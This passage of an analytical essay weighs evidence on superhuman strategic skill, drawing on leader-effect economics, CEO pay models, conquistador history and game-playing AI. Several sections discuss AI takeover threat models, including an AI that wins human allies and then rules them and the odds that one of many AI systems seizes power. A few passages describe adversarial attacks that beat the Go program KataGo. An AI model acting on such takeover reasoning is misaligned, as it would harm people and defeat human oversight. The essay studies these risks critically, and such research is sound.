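where ρ is the correlation between one leader's quality and the next one's. For example, suppose σ is 5 percentage points, *T* is five years, and successive leaders are unrelated. Chance alone would give changes with an SD of 3.2 points. With θ at 1.5, the SD would be 3.8. The gap is small, and researchers need dozens of deaths to detect it.

Jones and Olken's estimate of θ was 1.5 percentage points a year. Over ten years, that would make a country about 16% richer than it would have been under an average leader. Berry and Fowler got almost the same figure from their reshuffling test. Jones and Olken found that a leader's death had a detectable effect on growth only in autocracies, and the effect was strongest where no parties or legislature could restrain the ruler.

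There are two explanations for this, with different consequences for AI. If democratic institutions restrain leaders, even a superb strategist, whether in office or advising someone who is, could do little for the economy alone. If elections instead produce leaders of similar quality, a much better leader could still make a large difference. Berry and Fowler's test can't distinguish between these explanations either. Easterly and Pennings (2020) dispute the pattern itself in *Leader Value Added*, finding that leaders in autocracies are no more likely than leaders in democracies to have a statistically significant effect on growth.

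The economists Sebastian Ottinger and Nico Voigtländer looked for leader effects among European monarchs, who were chosen by birth, not ability. An early twentieth-century historian had graded both the monarchs and the condition of their countries, but he may have thought a king clever because the country did well. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore used inbreeding, which lowers ability on average. It is usually measured as the chance that a person inherits two copies of a gene from the same ancestor, which is 1/16 for a child of first cousins and 1/8 for a child of an uncle and niece. Charles II of Spain, whose parents were uncle and niece, was seriously disabled. Royal families didn't understand the danger, so they weren't trying to affect a king's ability when they married relatives, and his degree of inbreeding resembles a random draw.

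Ottinger and Voigtländer estimate the effect of a monarch's ability by dividing the difference in national performance between countries with more and less inbred rulers by the difference in those rulers' ability. If highly inbred monarchs were one standard deviation (SD) less able than others, and their countries did half an SD worse, each SD of ability would be worth half an SD of national performance. They found that abler monarchs improved their countries' fortunes, and that the effect was weaker where parliaments restrained the monarch, which agrees with Jones and Olken. But marriages between cousins also brought alliances and inheritances, which could affect a country in other ways. And inbreeding mostly produces unusually incapable rulers, so the study is better evidence of the damage an incapable ruler does than of what an exceptionally able one could add. *Looking for Leadership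 in Historical Context*, by Smith and Gray, adapts the reshuffling test, which doesn't depend on inbreeding, to long pre-modern records.

### Why the greatest successes may not show the greatest skill

Leader effects describe how much leaders vary as a group, and identifying the best individual is much harder. Easterly and Pennings conclude that a country's average growth under a leader is largely useless for measuring that leader's contribution. If leaders' quality has an SD of 1.5 points and yearly luck an SD of 5, as above, luck still has an SD of 2.2 in a five-year average, so only 31% of the variance between leaders' averages comes from quality. A leader whose country grew four points faster than expected over five years probably contributed a little over one point.

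Sport allows a more exact test because coaches get a new result every season. Berry and Fowler simulated the American professional football league 10,000 times with coaches who made no difference. In 62% of these simulations, at least one coach had a first season as good as the best real one. No real coach's record could be distinguished from luck until his fifth season. Only five of the 10,000 simulations produced a 17-season record as good as Bill Belichick's with the New England Patriots. A single four-year presidential term may be too short to show whether the president made a difference.

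Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu argued in 2012 that the most successful people may not be the most skilled, even on average. Extreme results are common in fields where success builds on earlier success, and in those fields they depend heavily on early luck.

In a simple model, half of all managers are skilled, with a 70% chance of success in a year, and half are ordinary, with a 50% chance. Half of each group work in steady markets, where each year's result is independent of the others. The rest work in markets where the first year's result repeats for ten years.

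| Successful years out of ten | Share of these managers who are skilled |
|---|---|
| 8 | 84% |
| 9 | 93% |
| 10 | 59% |

Nearly all the managers with ten successes come from markets where every later result repeats the first, so their records amount to one success. The managers with nine had to earn each success separately, so someone looking for the best manager should prefer them.

Greater success can be a sign of less skill when we compare people across fields where luck works differently. This doesn't happen within steady markets, where ten successes are better evidence of skill than nine. But famous leaders come from a mix of fields. A founder whose product became the standard, or a ruler whose early victory brought allies and tax revenue, may have been less skilled than someone with smaller, more regular successes. So the people usually named as the best human strategists may not be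 the most skilled, and if so, it would be easier for an AI to match their skill than their results.

### What a little more talent is worth

Even if leaders' results are this hard to tell apart, companies may have a reason to pay a few of them so much. In 2008 the economists Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier modeled the explanation already mentioned for Swedish pay, that a slightly better executive is worth a lot of money to a huge company.

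Rank companies by size, so that *S*(*n*) is the market value of the *n*th largest, and rank executives by talent, so that *T*(*n*) is the talent of the *n*th best. An executive's talent raises the company's value by a percentage, so the same talent is worth ten times as much money in a company ten times as large. The largest company can therefore outbid the others for the best executive, the next largest gets the next best, and so on. Any company could save money by hiring the executive one rank lower. It won't do so if the saving in pay, *w*, is no greater than the loss in value:

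*w*(*n*) − *w*(*n* + 1) = *C* × *S*(*n*) × [*T*(*n*) − *T*(*n* + 1)]

*C* is a constant, and adding up these steps gives every executive's pay. Gabaix and Landier take the *n*th largest company to be about 1/*n* the size of the largest, and assume that the talent gap between executives of neighbouring rank shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*^(1/3). Pay then rises with the cube root of company size, as it roughly does in practice, and the best executive earns 250^(1/3), or about 6.3, times as much as number 250.

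By the same calculation, these executives differ little in talent. If the 250th-largest company replaced its executive with the best one, its value would rise by just under half of its current executive's yearly pay. For a company worth $25 billion that pays its executive $8 million (round figures), the gain is about $3.9 million, or 0.016% of the company's value.

Taken literally, the model implies that executives' talent has a ceiling and that the best executive is very close to it. The distance below the ceiling grows with *n*^(2/3), where *n* is an executive's talent rank, so number 1 is about 40 times closer to it than number 250. But the formula only describes how talent is distributed at the top of the human population, and Gabaix and Landier inferred its shape from pay, so it is no evidence of a limit for AI.

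The model is more useful for estimating what talent outside the human range would be worth. If an AI could raise the value of the $25 billion company by 1%, the gain would be $250 million, more than 60 times the gain from replacing executive 250 with the best human. The model can't be used to tell whether such talent is possible. The high pay also depends on there being only one best executive. If every company could run a copy of the same AI, none would have to outbid the others, and its price would fall towards the cost of running it. The AI's effect on the economy could be far larger than a star executive's, but it would give any one company only a small advantage.

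In the model, replacing the 250th-ranked executive with the top-ranked one would add only about 0.16% to a company's value, even if the executive stayed for ten years and the gain came every year. Yet Jenter and colleagues found that sudden deaths moved share prices by an extra 3.6 percentage points on average. Part of the gap arises because their sample included small companies, and because some shareholders were glad to lose an overpaid or entrenched founder. Another reason may be that pay reflects the talent a board can recognise before hiring. If executives really differ by several percent, and boards can't tell in advance who will suit the company, then pay won't reflect most of the difference. In that case, an AI could help a company a great deal just by predicting which human to appoint.

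### Firms that don't use what others already know

Much of the possible improvement in management doesn't require anyone to be better than the best human. The economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen started a series of surveys in which interviewers telephone factory managers and ask open questions, such as how they learn of a problem with a machine, what happens when a target is missed, and how they decide whom to promote. The interviewers score each of 18 practices from 1 to 5. The managers don't know they are being scored, and the interviewers don't know how profitable the company is.

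Companies with higher management scores tend to be more productive and profitable, and they are less likely to fail. Scores differ widely between companies in the same country and industry. American companies scored best on average, but many still scored badly. Family firms that pass to the eldest son did particularly poorly. Low-scoring companies lack practices such as recording why a machine broke down, which other firms have done for decades.

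Companies might be well run because they can afford better management, so Bloom and colleagues ran an experiment in Indian textile factories. They gave some factories free advice from consultants on standard practices and compared them with others that got much less help. The advised factories became clearly more productive. Their owners often hadn't heard of the practices or hadn't believed they would be profitable.

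Bringing weaker firms up to the level of the best can raise average productivity more than improving the best firm further. If ten firms of equal size included one with a productivity of 100 and nine with 70, the average would be 73. A brilliant AI that made the best firm 20% better would raise the average to 75, while an ordinary one that brought the other nine up to the existing best would raise it to 100.

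Even when owners know about good practices, they may not trust managers outside the family with authority, and staff may resist changes that make their mistakes visible. An AI adviser could explain the practices to every factory owner at almost no cost, but an owner who won't listen to a consultant may not listen to an AI either. An AI could probably do more where it runs the records and schedules itself, because then nobody has to remember to write down why a machine stopped.

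## Historical cases of commanders and founders

Writers on AI usually cite the rare people who changed a whole continent, and averages over hundreds of firms or countries reveal little about them. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argues that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region when its technology and cunning are better than its opponents', but not much better. He concludes that a small AI taking over the world in mildly favourable circumstances is less implausible than people sometimes think. Kokotajlo, who later led the work on the AI 2027 scenario, is not a historian and invited corrections.

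### Three conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, had over 200,000. Cortés entered the city as a guest, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. In 1520 a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him. He left the city to fight it and recruited the survivors. The city then rose against the Spaniards, who fought their way out with heavy losses. Cortés returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, and won.

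Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He arranged a peaceful meeting with the emperor, Atahualpa, ambushed his retinue and took him hostage. For months he gave orders through Atahualpa, then killed him, allied with some Inca generals and ruled through puppets. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean from states that were far richer than Portugal and sometimes had more cannons than he did.

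Kokotajlo doesn't think technology can be the whole explanation. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left. But he thinks it unlikely that one small corner of Europe produced three military geniuses at once. He guesses that these men had better strategy and diplomacy because they had more practice. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Portugal had spent a century seizing ports around Africa, and Pizarro's plan closely resembled Cortés's.

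If so, the cases show a modest advantage that ordinary commanders could learn, and they don't show how good the best human strategist can be. Some historians agree that Cortés was not exceptional. Stefan Rinke grants that he was charismatic and a good organiser, but regards him as typical of the minor Spanish nobles who went to the Americas to make their fortunes. Dyck (2024) reviews Rinke's book along with seven other recent histories in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*.

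### Disease and allies

Readers objected that Kokotajlo had neglected disease. *Born to die* (Cook, 1998) argues that a few hundred Europeans destroyed the Aztec and Inca empires through diseases new to the Americas, not military force. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might require a period of chaos and disruption, but withdrew it after reading three long histories.

In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), the economic historian Philip Hoffman also thinks disease is too simple an explanation. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan at the end of 1520 and killed the Aztec king, leaving an inexperienced successor to face Cortés. But it killed Cortés's allies too, and enough Aztec warriors survived to hold out for three months under siege. Hoffman doubts that smallpox had reached the Incas before Pizarro did, although some epidemic had killed their ruler and helped to start a civil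 war. Atahualpa's bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000 men still outnumbered the Spaniards by more than 30 to 1 when Pizarro attacked. The people of South Asia had the same immunity as the Portuguese, so disease can't explain Afonso's victories at all.

The order of events in Mexico suggests that disease and skill both contributed to Cortés's victory. Before the smallpox epidemic, he had captured the emperor and won important allies, but he had also lost Tenochtitlan, which he retook only afterwards. When smallpox killed the leaders of allied peoples, he could replace them with men loyal to him. A less able diplomat might have gained nothing from the epidemic.

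Allies are a bigger problem for Kokotajlo's account. By his own figures, Spaniards made up only about one in 80 to one in 200 of the soldiers who took Tenochtitlan. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, says that native people saw the war as a civil war, with the Spaniards playing an important but secondary part. He now thinks even the phrase "native allies" is misleading, because local leaders often sought out the Spaniards. The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, had their own aims. So the 500 Spaniards are better described as joining a war between large powers and helping one side win than as defeating an empire of millions.

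Kokotajlo would reply that the Spaniards ended up in charge, since they later broke their treaties and ruled their former allies. He treats this as the more worrying precedent for AI. An AI wouldn't need an army of robots if some people followed its advice, defeated the others and then found that it ruled them. He has a point, but much of the Spaniards' advantage over the Tlaxcalans came after 1521, when more ships, settlers and officials arrived from Spain. An AI would need a similar source of growing power to turn an alliance into control.

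Afonso, by contrast, didn't conquer any large empire. Kokotajlo says that by 1513 Afonso had completed his plan to control the ocean's trade, but his attack on Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, failed that year, and spices kept reaching Egypt through the Red Sea. Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008) contrast the Mughal empire in India with the Inca empire that Pizarro brought down. They think the only European military asset that worked everywhere was the artillery fortress, which let Europeans hold what they had taken. J. C. Sharman, a scholar of international relations, argues in *Myths of military revolution* that before the Industrial Revolution Europeans expanded by finding local support and, above all, by deferring to powerful states. According to Times Higher Education's review of his book *Empires of the Weak*, large professional European armies fought the Ottoman empire in North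 Africa and eastern Europe but lost more often than they won.

Hoffman disagrees with Sharman about weapons. He thinks Europeans had better gunpowder technology, which he defines to include training, tactics and supply as well as guns. That definition leaves almost no distinction between technology and cunning, because an officer who has learned to keep soldiers in formation under fire has a skill he can use anywhere.

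### Unfamiliar methods

The Spaniards may have surprised their opponents without having better judgement. Atahualpa had just won a civil war, so he was presumably no fool, but he had never dealt with people who would request a meeting with a ruler and then seize him there. Pizarro knew that this had worked for Cortés.

Capturing a ruler was much less useful in Europe. In 1525 the army of the emperor Charles V captured Francis I of France in battle. France didn't collapse, because his mother governed as regent, and Francis renounced the treaty he had signed to get out of prison. Europeans had long experience of dealing with captured kings. The Inca state depended more heavily on one man's orders, and nobody had prepared for him to give those orders as a prisoner.

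The Incas learned quickly. According to Alan Covey, another of the historians in Dyck's review, they captured horses and made Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled in 1536 and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements. But the Spaniards already held the capital, Cuzco, where 190 of them survived a year-long siege by more than 100,000 men.

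This kind of advantage therefore lasts only until opponents adapt, but it can be decisive if the first surprise wins something they can't take back. It is also unclear how far it supports the idea of superhuman strategy. An AI could surprise people with unfamiliar methods even if its judgement were no better than theirs, and people could become much harder to surprise by studying what AI systems do in tests.

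### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo expects the objection that he picked unusual cases. He answers that three great conquests from the same small region in the same period can't be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors did not have many failures for every success. After reading about Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted that he would find a similar story from about the same time, and so found Afonso. But he was looking for another success, and someone looking for a disaster would have found one just as easily.

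| Leader and destination | Arrived | Force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés, Mexico | 1519 | About 500 | Took Tenochtitlan in 1521 |
| Pánfilo de Narváez, Florida | 1528 | 400 | Four survivors |
| Pizarro, Peru | 1532 | 168 | Captured the Inca emperor |
| Hernando de Soto, Florida | 1539 | Over 600 | Found no empire, died on the way |

Cortés had defeated Narváez on the Mexican coast in 1520. Only four of the people who landed with Narváez in Florida survived, and they took eight years to reach Mexico on foot, according to Macmillan's *Brutal Journey*. Francisco Vásquez de Coronado went north from Mexico in 1540 and didn't find the rich cities he expected either, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Adventurers Head North*.

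Kokotajlo could say that these men failed because Florida had no empire to conquer. That is probably true, and it shows how much the results depended on the target. Cortés and Pizarro each found a rich, centralised state whose ruler they could capture and whose enemies they could recruit, while de Soto found many separate chiefdoms.

Histories also give failures less space than successes. In 1534 Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's officers, tried to take the northern part of the Inca empire. Many of his people died in the snow of the Andes, and when he got across he learned that another Spaniard had arrived first. Dyck notes that most histories of the conquest of Peru mention this expedition only in passing.

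### Leaders whose success did not carry over

De Soto's failure in Florida is especially informative because he had already succeeded under Pizarro in Peru. He returned as one of the richest men in Spain, according to American Heritage, and spent his fortune on the largest and best-equipped army yet raised for the New World, according to History News Network. He had more than three times as many men as Pizarro and direct experience of the method that had worked in Peru, but these advantages helped him little.

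Steve Jobs had a similar setback in business but recovered. He left Apple in 1985 after losing a struggle for control and founded NeXT, which made advanced but expensive computers. Few people bought them, and the company stopped making them in 1993. Apple then bought NeXT for its software, which became the basis of the Mac's new operating system, and Jobs returned to lead Apple to far greater success than before.

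Jobs probably didn't lose his talent in 1985 and regain it in 1997. He may have become a better manager in between, but his surroundings also changed. Apple had a famous brand, loyal customers and an established range of products, while NeXT had to persuade people to buy an unfamiliar machine with little software. The record at NeXT shows that Jobs's ability was not enough by itself, but not that he was unimportant to Apple.

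We should expect many great successes not to carry over to a leader's next company, even if the leader's skill never changes. Quigley and Hambrick attributed about 16% of the variance in companies' results in recent decades to chief executives. Suppose all of that share comes from skill that a chief executive can take to another company. A leader whose results at one company were 3 SDs above average would then, on average, be only about half an SD above average at the next (0.16 × 3). The rest of the first result came from luck and from things that stayed at that company. An AI that moved between firms would face the same problem, although it could take complete records of what it had tried.

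### Ranking generals by their results

Ranking every known commander by defeats as well as victories avoids picking only famous successes. In 2017 the data analyst Ethan Arsht ranked generals with a method from baseball, where statisticians estimate how many more games a team wins with a certain player than with an ordinary replacement. Using Wikipedia's records of battles, he estimated each side's chance of winning from the size of the armies. A general who wins a battle that an ordinary one would have won 30% of the time gets a credit of 0.7, and one who loses it gets −0.3. Arsht added up each general's credits, and Napoleon had the highest total by a wide margin.

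The total depends heavily on how often a general fought. The table shows three imaginary generals who fought only battles with even odds.

| | Battles | Won | Total credit | Credit per battle | Chance of doing as well by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 50% |
| General B | 10 | 9 | 4.0 | 0.40 | 1% |
| General C | 50 | 30 | 5.0 | 0.10 | 10% |

C has the highest total and A the highest average, but B's record is the hardest to explain by luck. Napoleon fought dozens of battles, so ranking by totals favours him over commanders like Alexander the Great, who fought far fewer major ones. Part of Napoleon's lead may still reflect skill, because generals who keep losing seldom stay in command for fifty battles.

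The calculation also credits the general with everything about the army except its size. If better training and equipment let an army win 60% of its even battles under any competent commander, an average general would earn 4 points in 40 battles, as many as General B. Alexander inherited a superb army from his father, and Napoleon's early opponents had slower and less flexible armies than his. They later reorganised along French lines, and his victories became rarer. The ranking also doesn't account for the opposing general's skill, so beating an incompetent commander earns as much as beating a great one. Errors in the sources distort the ranking further, since winners tend to exaggerate how many enemies they faced. Estimates of the Aztec army at the final battle for Tenochtitlan range from 80,000 to 300,000.

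A more important problem for judging strategic capability is that the ranking scores battles rather than wars. Napoleon won at Borodino in 1812, entered Moscow a week later, and then lost most of his army on the retreat. Borodino raises his score, but the decision to invade Russia doesn't lower it. A general who got what he wanted by negotiating would get no credit.

ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, June 23, 2023 (On Historical Judgement)*, from a historian's blog, suggests judging people by whether they achieved their aims. Octavian largely did, because he rebuilt the Roman state around his own rule. Sulla had earlier tried to restore the old state and largely failed. Octavian would do badly in a ranking of generals, because Agrippa commanded his most important naval victories. The blog's standard is closer to what people mean by strategy, but it favours leaders with modest aims and can't separate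 a good plan from a lucky one.

### From possible to likely

One case is enough to show that an outcome is possible. Pizarro's capture of an emperor guarded by thousands of men shows that a small force can do such a thing. Similarly, the best career on record shows that the ceiling is at least that high, but not whether it is higher.

To find out how often skill produces such an outcome, we need to count the attempts. Suppose that thirty comparable expeditions set out and that each independently had a 5% chance of a spectacular success. The chance of at least two successes would be about 45%, so two great conquests wouldn't be surprising whether almost every expedition failed or half of them succeeded. We can't tell from Cortés and Pizarro alone which success rate is closer to the truth.

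Even a low success rate may make AI dangerous. If thirty AI systems each made one attempt to seize power, with the same independent 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed is about 79%. The attempts wouldn't really be independent, because people would strengthen their defences after the first failure and the other systems could learn from it. Cortés lost Tenochtitlan in 1520 and took it the following year.

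## Games in which machines have passed the best humans

Games are the one field in which people have measured room for improvement beyond the best human performance, because two chess players can meet a hundred times under the same rules. Cortés's campaign in Mexico happened only once, so nobody can measure how often he would have won.

### The gap in chess

The Elo formula turns the gap between two ratings into an expected score, and the ratings themselves come from results. After each game, a player's rating changes by

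*K* × (actual score − expected score)

where *K* is a constant, 10 for the strongest players. A grandmaster who beats an equal gains 5 points, and one who beats a beginner gains almost nothing.

Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, gives the highest human rating ever as 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached, and puts the best engines (chess programs) above 3600. With a gap of 718 points, an engine's expected score against Carlsen at his peak is

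1 / (1 + 10^(−718/400)) ≈ 0.984

From a hundred games Carlsen could expect one or two points, for example three draws and 97 losses.

However, humans earn their ratings mostly against other humans, and engines earn theirs against other engines. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 300 points to every engine's rating would not change any prediction about games between engines. If engine ratings are 300 points too high compared with human ones, the engine's expected score falls to 92%. If they are 300 points too low, it rises to 99.7%. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but nobody doubts that engines are stronger.

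Human chess players have also improved. Stafford describes a 2020 study of 125 years of professional tournaments, which measured how often players chose the move that the engine Stockfish rates best. That share has risen steadily, and faster among players born after about 1980, who could practise against strong programs while they were young.

### How close engines are to perfect play

In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that checkers ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Marion Tinsley, the best human player, lost fewer than ten games in a career of more than forty years, so the best human play in checkers was already close to perfect.

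Nobody has solved chess, but the best engines draw most of their games against each other from the normal starting position. Tournament organisers make the engines start from lopsided openings to get more decisive results. If a perfect player beat today's best engine once in 20 games and drew the rest, the perfect player would score 52.5%. That corresponds to a lead of only 17 rating points, compared with the 718 points between the engines and Carlsen. But draws are imperfect evidence that engines play almost perfectly, because two engines with the same blind spot would also draw with each other.

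Perfect play, in the mathematical sense, guarantees the best possible result against an opponent who never errs, but it isn't necessarily the best way to beat people. In a position that is lost against a perfect opponent, every move leads to the same result, so the theory gives no reason to prefer one. A player who knows what mistakes people tend to make can still win from there against a human opponent.

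### Starting without a queen

The open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero has versions made to start with fewer pieces than their opponents. The project's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports a match against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, and its *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers games at rook odds.

| Leela starts without | Opponents | Time for each player | Leela's wins, draws and losses |
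|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 14, 2, 2 |
| A rook | Grandmasters from the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39, 11, 9 |
| A rook | 17 players from club level to international master | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18, 8, 5 |

The Elo formula can turn such scores into ratings. In the slow games, Leela scored 22 points out of 31, or 71%, against opponents with an average rating of 2166. That suggests a rating 155 points higher than theirs, at 2321. In the fast games, it scored 75% against an average of 2714, which gives 2909. So with the same handicap, Leela performed about 600 points better when its opponents had less time, although it played fast in both cases.

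The project estimates that a fair slow match would need an opponent rated about 2400 if the engine started without a rook, and about 2600 if it started without a knight. Carlsen's peak rating was 282 points above 2600, so his expected score in a slow match with an extra knight would be about 84%. In slow games, the gap that leaves the best human almost no chance on even terms is therefore worth less than a knight. If strategy worked like this, an AI as far above Bismarck as engines are above Carlsen would almost always beat him with equal resources, but he could perhaps stop it with a moderately larger army and time to think. In a crisis that left people only minutes to decide, they would need a much larger advantage.

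The humans mostly lost their extra rook through a series of small errors in complicated positions. In Jerusalem, nobody who scored below 97% on a chess website's measure of accuracy beat Leela at rook odds, and some players who scored above 90% lost.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes an even larger handicap, in which Leela gave up its queen in exchange for a knight. The project offered $300 to the first strong titled player to get a winning score over 30 consecutive fast games. Leela scored over 86% in about the first 300 games, mostly against international masters. The organisers then gave players an extra second per move. Several grandmasters tried and failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best at fast chess, won 20–14 after losing more than he won on his first day. Leela often aimed for closed positions, where even a player who is far ahead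 has trouble finding a way to win.

### When human partners stopped helping

In 2005, teams of a human and a chess engine could still beat engines playing alone. That year, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mix of people and programs, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. By contrast, players in top-level correspondence chess, who have days for each move and may use engines, now draw nearly every game.

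A human partner helps a game engine only if they correct more of its mistakes than they spoil good moves. Suppose the human corrects half of the engine's mistakes but spoils 1% of its good moves. If the engine errs on 10% of its moves, the human corrects five moves in every hundred and spoils about one. If it errs on only 1%, the same human corrects one move in every two hundred and spoils about two, which makes the play worse overall.

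The same applies to the human chief executive with AI advisers whom Barak and Edelman imagine. A company's plans will fail much more often than an engine's moves, but many of those failures will be unforeseeable, and a human who can't recognise a bad plan in advance can't correct it.

### Go and its blind spots

Go players have studied their game for thousands of years, so it is a good test of whether a long tradition brings people close to a ceiling. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver of DeepMind recalls that AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was so strange that players wondered whether the operator had made a mistake. Go players learn as children to play that kind of move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth.

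AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go by playing itself for 40 days. It rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people play, then abandoned some of them for its own, which top players now use. So the best ideas professionals had developed over many centuries still fell short of the best possible play. It would be surprising if diplomats, who get much worse feedback, had come closer to the limit in their field.

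In Go, the gap between the best programs and the best professionals is still modest when measured in handicap stones, the extra stones a weaker player can start with. In 2018 Ke Jie, one of the strongest professionals, lost to Tencent's program Fine Art despite a two-stone head start. Professionals generally expect to do well against the best programs with a few more stones.

Superhuman programs can also have serious weaknesses. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program only to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It learned to let KataGo form a ring around a small group of its stones, and then to surround the ring. KataGo kept rating the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The attacking program won over 90% of its games against KataGo, although amateurs could easily beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, then learned the trick and won 14 of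 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. KataGo's developers trained it against the trick, but researchers found new versions of it that still worked.

KataGo had learned mostly from games against itself, in which no player would have tried the attackers' odd strategy, so it was unprepared for it. The attackers needed a huge number of practice games against an unchanging copy of KataGo. A rival can't practise like that against a human minister, but could against an AI negotiator that anyone can buy.

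### Luck in poker

Unlike chess and Go, poker involves chance, and players can't see each other's cards. In 2017 the program Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em, even though its developers gave them a nightly record of every hand it had held. Players normally see an opponent's hand only about a third of the time. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, Noam Brown, one of the developers, says people in poker had not believed that winning by such a large margin was possible. He thinks they realised that the game's skill ceiling was much higher than they had supposed.

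Some of Libratus's advantage came from very large bets, which good players avoided. They usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot, but Libratus sometimes bet a hundred times the pot, which left opponents with strong hands agonising over whether it was bluffing. Professionals had associated such bets with bad players, who make them for no reason, but now use them much more. Nearly all of them had been making the same mistake in avoiding these bets, much as football coaches may all follow the same rule of thumb.

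In 2019 Pluribus, by the same developers, beat professionals at tables of six. It won about five big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands. (A big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing their cards.) Among professionals this is a high rate, but luck is far larger in the short run. If the results of 100 hands have an SD of 100 big blinds, a typical figure for this kind of poker, a player with Pluribus's advantage has these chances of being ahead:

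| Hands played | Expected winnings | SD from luck | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 100 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 69% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 3,160 | 94% |

A poker player's expected winnings grow in proportion to the number of hands played, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. Even 10,000 hands would have left a lot of doubt, so the researchers used a statistical method to remove much of the luck from the results. A single evening of play would hardly be enough to identify the best poker player in the world, and Bismarck's dozen or so great decisions would be even weaker evidence of his skill.

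### Hidden armies

Stratego hides much more information than poker does. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible starting hands in hold'em. A player who advances boldly only with strong pieces also reveals which pieces are strong, so the value of a bold move depends on how often the player would make it with a weak one.

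DeepMind's Stratego program DeepNash, introduced in *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022), ranked third among players on the website Gravon, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In 2025 Ataraxos, a program described in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), went further. One of its networks learns from self-play to choose moves, and another learns to guess the hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos draws many plausible arrangements of the opponent's pieces, plays each candidate move forward from them, and shifts towards the moves that did best. It still picks partly at random so that opponents can't read its bluffs.

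Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom a fellow competitor calls the best player ever. The games took place over three weeks to give Niemeijer time to look for weaknesses, and he knew the program would not adapt to him. Training the program cost only a few thousand dollars.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, did something similar for an online war game in which players see only the area around their own territory and have half a second per turn. Their program beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. The next table converts the scores in these games into rating gaps using the Elo formula.

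| Game | Machine's expected or actual score | Equivalent rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, engine against Carlsen's peak | 98% | 718 |
| Stratego, Ataraxos against Niemeijer | 85% | 301 |
| Generals.io, against the two strongest humans | 74% and 64% | 180 and 100 |
| Six-player poker, ahead after 100 hands | 52% | 14 |

These gaps don't show how much room there is to improve on human skill. Good Stratego players have to take risks and randomise, so Sokota and colleagues expect a competent player to beat a champion more often than in chess. The same advantage in skill wins fewer games when luck and guesswork matter more. Generals.io has only several thousand active players, so its best players are presumably further from their potential than the best of many millions of chess players. Its short turns also favour a machine.

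### Negotiation

Diplomacy, a board game about Europe before the First World War, comes closer to statecraft. Seven players negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them together, and promises are not binding. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero, which combines a language model with a planning system, played 40 games in an anonymous online league and did very well, though it fell well short of the human record. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) reports that Cicero scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

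Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 more games with players from Diplomacy forums. Cicero won 20, but copies of it filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if everyone had been equally good. Cicero also held much more territory than humans who played the same countries. Playing Austria, it finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres, the places that count as points, compared with 1.0 for humans.

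Cicero won at Diplomacy mostly through tactics. Wongkamjan and colleagues had the human players enter their planned moves before each round of talks, to see whose suggestions changed those plans. Humans succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other humans, and Cicero succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts. Humans also suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, twice the share for messages from other people, although Cicero broke its commitments less often than they did. In separate games between copies of Cicero, being able to exchange messages added at most 0.2 supply centres, while playing France instead of a middling country added 2.8.

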